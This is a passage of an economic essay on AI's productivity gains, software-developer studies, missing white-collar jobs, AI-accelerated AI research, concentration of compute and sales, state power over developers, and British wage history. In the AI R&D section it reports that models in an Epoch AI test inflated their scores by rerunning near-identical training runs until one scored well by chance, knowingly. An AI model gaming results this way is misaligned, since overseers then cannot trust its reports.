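The share is measured by value, so a task counts for more if the economy spends more on it. Suppose AI affects tasks that make up 20 per cent of the economy and cuts their cost by 25 per cent. The gain is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5 per cent. The economy can do the same work with 5 per cent fewer resources and use the savings to produce something else. This 5 per cent is the total gain. If it arrived evenly over ten years, it would add about 0.5 percentage points a year to growth in that period and nothing afterwards. That annual rate is close to Crafts's figure for electricity in the United States between 1899 and 1929.

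The best-known estimate of this kind is much lower. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks. He assumed that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested a 27 per cent saving on labour, and since labour is a little over half of costs, he put the saving in total costs at 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade.

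Acemoglu's method has held up better than the numbers he used in it. The 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, in which a firm often had to pay for a system built for one purpose. A firm can now apply the same general model to many tasks, at prices that keep falling. The 27 per cent came from studies of people using early chatbots for writing and customer support, before AI agents could carry out long pieces of work unattended. The list of affected tasks dates from 2023 and is probably also too short. The 5 per cent example is roughly Acemoglu's calculation without the profitability limit and with a larger cost saving, and its result is more than seven times as high.

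Whatever numbers are used, the formula is unsuitable for AI that speeds up invention, because it only measures how much cheaper existing tasks get. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, treats innovation as a separate channel through which AI raises productivity. If research accounts for 3 per cent of the economy and AI halves its cost, the formula gives a one-off gain of 1.5 per cent. But most of the value of research comes from what people later do with the discoveries. If faster research doubled productivity growth from 1.25 to 2.5 per cent a year, productivity would be 13 per cent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and 85 per cent higher after fifty. Growth might not stay that high, because ideas get harder to find. Even so, the formula can't be used to argue against an intelligence explosion, because it leaves out faster invention from the start.

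### What happened when programmers got AI

Programmers took up AI early and use it heavily, so their work is the best evidence so far of what happens when a task becomes much cheaper. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, the bundles of code changes that developers submit for review. It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

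AI caused only part of this. Developers began using the tools at different times, so He and colleagues could compare each person's output before and after, relative to co-workers whose use did not change in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Output rose about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain grew with use. But developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, and those with a busy project ahead may have had more reason to start and to use it heavily. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give increases of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The study is good evidence that AI raised output at this company, but weaker evidence of how much.

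Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, much as electric motors did more for new factories than for old ones. The bottleneck also moved to code review, where each reviewer had to deal with about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring but does not show whether the extra code was worth having.

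Ten months is very fast compared with factory electrification, which is evidence against a forecast of decades, at least for software firms. But the company was an unusually favourable case. It set no limit on spending, and its monthly bill for one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. The researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how AI affects software production, from writing code to releasing it. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing platform, through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work unattended. By 2026 many people who appeared not to use AI were using it privately, so the researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week a year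 earlier. The table shows developers' output after they had adopted all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

A seventeenfold increase in code led to only a 30 per cent increase in finished versions, because people still had to decide what to build, check the code and prepare it for release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ, the ease of substitution in Jones's weak-link model, is only 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. At that value, if a process has two equally important inputs, an unlimited supply of one would raise output by only 26 per cent. New apps became more common from mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces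 they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

This study was not a randomised experiment either. People may adopt a tool just as they start a large project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues dealt with this by matching on recent activity and running the same test on non-AI coding tools. They could say little about software that companies write for their own use, where some of the largest benefits may be. An earlier paper, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), estimated that AI was writing 29 per cent of functions in the programming language Python in the US, and that this had raised developers' online code contributions by only 3.6 per cent.

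These results support the view of Jones, and of Narayanan and Kapoor, that a fall in the cost of one task is a poor guide to how much final output will rise. But the part of the work left to humans may not last long. At He's company, AI took over much of the reviewing within months of the reviewers becoming overloaded.

### The missing office jobs

The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had kept to its path from 2005 to 2019, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour research group, and RAISE US, which a former US commerce secretary co-founded (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to roughly 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer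 people, not from layoffs.

The shortfall is about 4.5 per cent of the expected total, which is large enough to matter, but comparing an outcome with a trend does not show what caused the gap. The researchers name two possible causes other than AI: companies had too many staff after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose at about the time generative AI arrived, which gave companies another reason to stop hiring. They also found that in industries where AI is widespread, the proportion of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. This is only weak evidence that AI contributed, because those industries differ in other ways too.

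Brynjolfsson and colleagues came closer to isolating AI's effect. They used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and adjusted for anything that affected a whole firm at once. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it, and they remained when the researchers left out technology firms. The adjustment would mostly remove the effect of higher interest rates if they made a firm cut all its hiring, but not the effect of a firm's decision to cut junior programmers in particular for reasons unrelated to AI.

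The adjustment came mainly through employment and hardly at all through pay. This fits Leo XIV's fear of job losses better than his claim about falling wages. It also makes the example of radiology less reassuring, because an occupation can survive while the people who would have entered it go elsewhere, and a count of current workers would not show the change for years.

### AI doing AI research

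Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend more on what happens inside a few laboratories than on the wider economic change so far. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The growth is striking, but the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models and depends on what counts as leading. In June, according to The Decoder, Anthropic put the human share of directional decisions in the single digits, which is hard to reconcile with 26 per cent unless the two figures measure different things.

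The share of work AI does is also different from how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead.

Staff from METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises them. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed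 that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. For models from all developers together, it found a speed-up of 1.4 times.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind these conclusions. The conclusions are also limited to well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues raised the possibility that a company could double its progress on these tasks without doubling it on the ones that most customers pay for.

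Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a much stronger conclusion. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. Her extrapolation depends on the acceleration compounding, and one year of faster progress is too short to tell whether it will. A doubling of speed could be the start of a loop in which each improvement brings the next one sooner, or it could be a single step up to a new steady pace. In the terms that Chan and colleagues use, r might be above or below 1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, a bottleneck such as scarce compute may become visible only once research is fast enough to be limited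 by it.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. It attributed the unusually strong results of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

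The two statements may be compatible. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory needs ever more research effort to keep up a steady pace. AI could be supplying that extra effort, which would be a real contribution even though progress did not accelerate. But the October finding deserves more weight, because it was based on numbers, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general impression in an interview.

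*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's direct test of whether AI can come up with a new idea and make it work, which the figures above do not measure. Epoch AI asked models to invent a technique for improving a language model after its main training, and compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, adjusted for the extra time its method took. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

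Both models also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and their records show that they knew it would have this effect. Newer models that had probably learned about the human technique during training did better but still failed to match it, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult.

The comparison is somewhat harsh because Epoch AI chose a technique that had worked, and most ideas that human researchers try fail. A good researcher with the same chips and deadline might also have found nothing. The comparison also covers only one task, and models have since improved. In another experiment, Anthropic compared the next steps that its model and a human researcher chose at difficult moments in real research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the model matched the human's judgement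 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

The inflated results may be harder to fix than the weak ideas. Even if a laboratory runs a million AI researchers, the number of people limits the pace of research if it can't trust the AI researchers' reports and people have to check every result. Software companies already use machines for much of their code review. An AI company could do the same with its research, but it would be relying on models to catch the kind of exaggeration that models produced in Epoch AI's test.

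## How concentrated AI is among firms and states

OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research on other companies' chips, so a list of the leading laboratories is a poor guide to who owns the hardware. Neither that list nor a list of hardware owners shows who has political power, which is the ability to decide what other people, including governments, may do. Market share, the part of an industry's sales or capacity that one company holds, often goes with political power but doesn't have to. A company that sold all of a country's table salt would have a monopoly but little say in its laws, while a newspaper with a tenth of the readers might force a minister to resign.

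### From chip-making machines to customers

The AI supply chain is most concentrated in its early stages. Making the most advanced chips requires machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, supplies them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of these chips. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe several companies in chip design, equipment and manufacturing as near-monopolists in their part of the process. They cite an early 2024 estimate that the American designer Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors.

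That figure overstates Nvidia's hold on AI, because AI also runs on chips other than graphics processors. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google holds about 25 per cent of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and that chips of Google's own design provide around three-quarters of this. These chips therefore make up almost a fifth of the total, which leaves at most about four-fifths for Nvidia. Amazon also designs AI chips, and Anthropic uses them in very large numbers. Governments still have power over Nvidia despite its market share, and American export controls have restricted what it can sell to China.

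According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The data miss some chips, so the exact share is uncertain, but ownership clearly became more concentrated.

The companies that use the compute are a different group. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading laboratories were using in December 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 0.6 million. The uncertainty ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been using more.

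These estimates add up to 6.1 million. Between 12 and 16 million were running worldwide, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips, so the five laboratories used between 38 and 51 per cent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that much of the rest goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. The title includes "yet" because OpenAI was quadrupling its compute every year while the world total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together grew at that pace from a 20 per cent share, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. They probably could not keep up that pace for long, because chip production would eventually limit their growth.

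AI is even more concentrated by country. Most AI compute has gone to the United States. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train the leading models in Epoch AI's database. Other countries own a fair number of chips but train hardly any of the largest models.

The strongest models on public sale in late 2026 came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Firms' shares of AI sales have changed faster than their shares of chips. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models, including those sold by Microsoft, accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, according to figures used by Korinek and Vipra. Anthropic has since caught up. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI cites reports that it was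 approaching $45 billion by May. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI's does not.

### Why training favours large companies

A developer has to pay for training before it has a single customer, but it can then run as many copies of the model as its chips allow. If training costs F and serving each customer costs c, then with N customers

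cost per customer = F/N + c

If training costs $1 billion and each customer costs $10 a year to serve, a company with 10 million customers spends $110 on each in the first year, and one with 100 million spends $20. The larger company can charge half as much as the smaller one and still make more money. Korinek and Vipra point out that one model can also serve many industries, so a company that has trained it for programmers can sell it to doctors and travel agents after some cheaper extra training.

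The same reasoning limits how many competitors can survive. If customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and staying at the frontier takes $15 billion a year in training, the market has room for four companies. If training costs then triple while that $60 billion doubles, there is room for two. Spending on compute for the leading systems had been roughly tripling each year when Korinek and Vipra wrote. They thought this made monopoly increasingly likely but that fast market growth had the opposite effect, and they did not claim to know which effect would be stronger.

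The changes between drafts of their paper show how risky it is to guess how concentrated AI will be. In the first draft, from September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large lead and most of the market. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4, and the top four were so close that users preferred the best model to the fourth-best only 58 per cent of the time. Musk's company reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

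When products are that similar, customers choose the cheaper one, and competition can push prices down towards the cost of serving a customer, leaving nothing to pay for training. OpenAI cut its price for a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than twenty months. Its losses have continued despite much higher sales. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts the company's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at $10.9 billion. Low prices are good for customers, but they may not last. Korinek and Vipra recall that many online platforms went through years of costly competition, until most competitors gave up and the survivors could raise prices.

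AI lacks one of the forces that produced those platform monopolies. People join a social network because their friends are on it, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up. But AI can help build better AI, and Korinek and Vipra think this could let the laboratory with the best internal model pull steadily further ahead. The market figures don't show this so far. Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025 and still caught up with it in sales.

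### A boom smaller than the railways but in fewer hands

Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The total is $720–740 billion. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Epoch AI expects global AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Some of the four companies' spending goes on other things, such as warehouses, but they clearly account for most of the AI investment boom.

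The British Railway Mania of the 1840s was much larger relative to the economy of its time. Railway investment peaked in 1847 at £43.9 million in an economy of £604 million, based on the figures in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko 2010), and made up half of all British investment that year. *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (Ahamed 2026) puts the US railway boom of the 1870s at 2–3 per cent of national income. The figure for 2026 comes from *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein 2026).

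| Boom | Spending counted | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1847 | Railways | 7.3% |
| Britain, average of 1846–48 | Railways | 6.1% |
| United States, 1870s | Railways | 2–3% |
| United States, third quarter of 2026 | Computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings | 2.5% |

Even the 2.5 per cent figure overstates the AI boom a little. American businesses spent an average of 1.3 per cent of national income on the same things between 2009 and 2024, so the boom has added only about 1.2 points.

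The money for British railways came almost entirely from individuals, among them Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, who bought shares in many separate companies. These small investors may have had little say in how their railways were run, but no four companies decided where most of the track would go. Today a handful of very profitable companies pay for much of the building of AI infrastructure themselves, although it now takes most of their operating profits. The AI boom is therefore more concentrated than the railway boom, though it is smaller.

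Railway companies also needed Parliament, because only Parliament could make landowners sell. It held long hearings on each line and authorised 4,538 miles in 1846, more than in any other year of the mania. Data centres similarly depend on public decisions for electricity or water. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, reports that data centres used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and that new ones there must now supply generation or storage to match their demand. In Chile, a court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre because the assessment had ignored the effect of climate change on the local aquifer. Google withdrew the design and said it would propose one cooled by air. But a company can often build its next data centre in another country, whereas a railway from London to Birmingham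 needed land between the two cities.

Governments have also grown. Railway investment in 1847 equalled about three-quarters of the British government's tax revenue. American taxes at all levels were about $5 trillion in 2008, by Odlyzko's figure, and $730 billion is 15 per cent of even that outdated total. Leo XIV's claim that technology companies have more resources than many governments may well be true of small states, but it is not true of the US government, under which most of these companies operate.

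### Chinese models on American servers

One company pays to train an open-weight model, and everyone else can then use it. The best open-weight models are Chinese. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China reported, after a seven-month investigation, that American companies from start-ups to the Fortune 500 were increasingly adopting these models. The models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American systems, and the chairs concede that no American developer offers an open-weight model that competes on price and performance.

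IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how two companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so market shares based on revenue exclude this use and make the industry look more concentrated than it is.

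The chairs see a danger of dependence on the models, and compare them with the Huawei telecoms equipment that Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Alibaba cannot switch off a copy that Airbnb has already downloaded and does not automatically see the data that the copy processes. Airbnb depends on Alibaba mainly for the next version, which still matters because models become outdated quickly. DoorDash estimates that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. The chairs also worry that the models may have flaws or biases that ordinary tests do not detect, which would give a developer some influence over users it never deals with.

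How far Chinese models lag behind American ones depends on the task. According to the report, an American developer found in September 2026 that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairs conclude that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. They also say that major Chinese developers used false accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If so, the gap is small partly because the leading developers sell access to their best models. Rivals would find it harder to catch up with a laboratory that kept its strongest models for its own use.

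The supply of free models may not last either. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave away its early Llama models partly because they were not good enough to sell against the leaders. A company in that position has less reason to give models away once it catches up. The House report says that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and have support from state funds and state-owned shareholders, so how long they keep giving models away is partly a political decision.

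Open-weight models also do nothing to reduce the power of the companies that own the hardware, because firms still need chips to run them. Marciniak makes this point about smaller models and rented computing as well. They make it easier to enter the market, but the new firms still need advanced chips and large cloud providers.

### Standard Oil's shrinking share

Standard Oil, which John D. Rockefeller built up in the 1870s, is the usual example of a company that was too powerful. *The American Petroleum Industry* (Williamson, Andreano and Menezes, 1966) records its share of American refining capacity over three decades. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's share of spending on generative AI was about as large as Standard's share of refining in 1906. Anthropic has since caught up with OpenAI in sales, and no company owns nearly that large a share of the world's AI compute.

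| Company | Market | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil, 1880 | American oil-refining capacity | 90–95% |
| Standard Oil, 1899 | American oil-refining capacity | 82% |
| Standard Oil, 1906 | American oil-refining capacity | 70% |
| Standard Oil, 1911 | American oil-refining capacity | 64% |
| OpenAI (including sales through Microsoft), end of 2023 | Spending on generative AI | 69% |
| Nvidia, early 2024 | Graphics processors for data centres | 98% |
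| Google, end of 2025 | AI compute sold since 2022 | about 25% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | AI compute in use | 10–15% |

Standard Oil lost nearly a third of its market share before the government broke it up in 1911. Prospectors found oil in Texas, California and elsewhere, more places than one company could control. Some of the new oil was poorly suited to making lamp oil, Standard's main product, so the company largely left it to others, who sold it as fuel. Standard's share of fuel oil fell from 85 per cent in 1899 to 31 per cent in the years after 1906.

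AI may not disperse as the oil industry did, because the oil business was cheap to enter. Williamson and colleagues write that start-up costs were a minimal barrier to newcomers. Musk's rapid entry into AI shows that newcomers can still reach the frontier, but only if they have billions of dollars to spend. His company, the most successful recent newcomer, has since rented one entire data centre and part of another to Anthropic, so it now also supplies a rival.

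A company can lose market share without becoming weaker. American output of refined oil grew more than eightfold between about 1880 and 1909. If capacity grew at a similar rate, Standard was refining roughly six times as much oil in 1909 as in 1880, even though its share had dropped by almost a third. Congress and the courts had more reason to worry about it by then. An AI company could likewise lose customers to five competitors and still become far more important to the economy because the economy uses more AI.

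Standard's early power also came from transport. In the late 1870s it controlled nearly all the facilities for collecting crude oil and moving it to refineries, so a rival with its own refinery could still depend on Standard to supply it. AI developers can depend on cloud computing providers in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several providers, but it is a good reason to examine the owners of compute as carefully as the makers of chatbots.

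### Governments and the companies they regulate

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could take a leading company's best products off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what may leave the country or reach foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Anthropic's rapidly growing revenue did not protect it, and nobody could have predicted the outcome of such a dispute from a railway or oil company's market share.

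That same month, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says that it does not create a licence. But OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's article treats the result as licensing in practice. OpenAI would have found it difficult to refuse, having just watched a competitor lose two models for nearly three weeks. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was declining to release information about the framework.

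If the government can hold back a model by a private request, then power over AI has moved from companies to a few officials in the executive branch, and neither legislators nor the public can easily check how they use it. Fewer people might end up making the decisions than before. Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that emergency controls lead to licensing looks well founded here, although one summer is too short to show that the controls will be permanent.

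The order was effective because Anthropic keeps its models on servers and sells access to them. A government cannot withdraw an open-weight model this way, since thousands of people may have copies that the developer cannot recall. AI is easier for a state to control when a few companies hold it, so dispersing it weakens the state as well as the companies. There is therefore some tension between reducing private power and keeping governments able to stop a dangerous model.

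The government still depends on the companies for much of what it knows about AI. The House report's evidence about Zhipu came partly from an American AI developer that competes with Zhipu and would gain from restrictions on it. The finding may be correct, and a federal standards agency also judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight system for cyberattacks so far. But officials are in a weaker position when they have to ask companies how dangerous a technology is than when they can find out for themselves. Universities are also becoming less of an alternative, since industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, up from 60 per cent a year earlier, according to figures cited by Marciniak.

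The European Union's power comes instead from regulation. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined at most $1.5 billion. OpenAI planned to spend more than thirty times that on compute in 2026, so restricted market access is the more serious threat.

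Europe trains very few of the largest models, so its leverage over AI companies is the threat to cut off their access to European customers. The threat works as long as the companies want European sales more than Europeans need their AI. If hospitals and factories came to rely on these models, a ban would hurt Europe more than it would today. A small country without much compute or a large market has hardly any leverage unless it is home to a company like ASML.

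In China, companies are harder to separate from the state, because state funds own shares in AI developers and public money pays for some of their compute. The American and Chinese governments can each give orders to the companies on their own territory, and those companies can set terms for almost everyone else. For the rest of the world, the practical question is often which of the two governments has power over its AI suppliers.

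### Seven founders and a trust

The companies make their own decisions within the limits that governments set, and sometimes very few people make them. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, dated 26 October 2026, gives public shareholders almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects most of the board. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else.

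Anthropic's founders have each promised to give away 80 per cent of their stake, and they can do so without losing that vote. Pius XI complained in 1931 that a few people directed wealth they often did not own. This arrangement would let the founders do the same, though for a purpose he might have found less objectionable. Anthropic could argue that investors who want quick profits would otherwise push it to cut corners on safety. But outsiders have to trust the founders' judgement and have limited means of correcting it.

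The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, and directors chosen by the trust might oppose them. But amendments could change the trust's powers. The structure would be much the same whether Anthropic had 5 per cent of the market or 95, which is one reason market share is a poor measure of how many people are in charge.

### Does AI simply extend the power of Big Tech?

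The AI Now Institute, an American research group that campaigns against the power of technology companies, argues that very little of this concentration is new. Its report *Artificial Power* describes AI as fundamentally a way of concentrating power in large technology firms. Google, Microsoft and Meta spent years accumulating data, computing equipment and money, and companies with the most of all three have an advantage in AI. On this view, the same companies stayed in charge even though ChatGPT changed the product. Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic.

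The five largest owners of compute were already very large companies before ChatGPT appeared, and their share of compute rose by eight percentage points in less than two years. They can profit from AI even if they don't build the best models, because rival laboratories pay them for compute. Marciniak lists the conflicts of interest that arise when one company is supplier, investor and competitor to the same customer. Such a company could keep scarce chips for its own models, or build its own assistant into office software that businesses already use.

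The evidence on models is less favourable to the theory. Two of the three leading developers are young companies, and they have been increasing their compute faster than the industry as a whole. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra feared that Microsoft could stifle OpenAI, because it was then OpenAI's only cloud provider. OpenAI has since signed agreements with Google and Amazon. Anthropic rents from both of those, as well as from Musk's company and the specialist provider CoreWeave, which makes it much harder for any one of them to pressure it. The large firms' investments in these laboratories give them a share of the profits but do not seem to give them control, since Microsoft did not stop OpenAI from taking its business elsewhere.

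AI Now's economic claims have dated badly. Its 2025 report said that AI had no profitable uses or prospect of any, and that its business model lacked steady revenue. Anthropic alone has since reached tens of billions of dollars in annualised sales. But OpenAI loses money despite its revenue, so the institute could still be right that the industry is in a bubble. It also expects the big companies to benefit from the building of data centres even if the boom fails. That is more doubtful, because AI chips lose their value quickly, and investors in Britain's railways mostly did badly even though the country used the lines for generations.

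The institute's argument about people's lives is stronger than its argument about markets. It argues that AI is mostly something that employers, banks and officials use on other people, who often cannot see how it reached a decision or contest it. Competition between AI developers does little about this. If an automated system wrongly refuses someone a loan, it doesn't help them that the bank had six suppliers to choose from, or that the system was free to download. Government control of the developers wouldn't help them much either, because governments use such systems too. AI Now's own examples include immigration enforcement.

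AI Now also calls the companies' power inflated and "poised for disruption", which seems inconsistent with its picture of firms that win whatever happens. The events of June 2026 suggest one way to reconcile the two, which is that the companies have a great deal of power over customers, workers and small countries, but much less over the government that can order their models off the market. Whether the government's power over the companies protects anyone else depends on whom the government answers to.

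## Whether the forces that spread industrial wealth and power would work again

Before 1832, fewer than one British man in ten could vote, and Parliament answered mainly to landowners. Factory workers had no say in the laws that governed their work, and for decades they gained little from the machines they operated. By 1900, wages had caught up with output and most men could vote. Anyone who expects AI's gains to spread in the same way is assuming that whatever caused these changes would work again, but only some of the likely causes would survive in an economy that needed few workers.

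### How far wages fell behind

In 1845 Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, wrote that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared this claim with the national statistics and found it largely right. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 per cent, but the average real wage (pay adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. The return on capital rose from about 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the mid-nineteenth.

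Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. The new technology required mills and machines, and each job in a growing town also required housing and streets. Employers could not easily replace missing equipment with more workers. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, the equivalent of σ in Jones's model, at about 0.2 in 1810. Because capital was scarce and hard to replace, its owners could claim a growing share of income. They saved and invested part of their profits, and by about 1850 there was enough capital to match the technology. After that, higher productivity raised wages too.

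A growing population made the shortage worse, because each new worker needed equipment and a home. When Allen ran his model without population growth, wages hardly lagged behind output. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly, so population growth alone cannot explain the pause. The model does not include unions or votes. If Allen is right, the high profits that workers resented also funded the investment that later raised their wages.

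Other economic historians dispute the figures. Most wage records give pay per day without showing how many days a year people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal Wages?*, looked at workers hired by the year and concluded that the daily figures understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution. Gregory Clark, using different wages and prices, is more optimistic still. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, sees no good reason to prefer either series, but using newer output data he still finds a smaller gap than Allen did.

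| Change, 1780–1840 | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | 46% | 12% |
| Crafts | 38% | 21% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | – | 35% |
| Clark | – | 46.5% |

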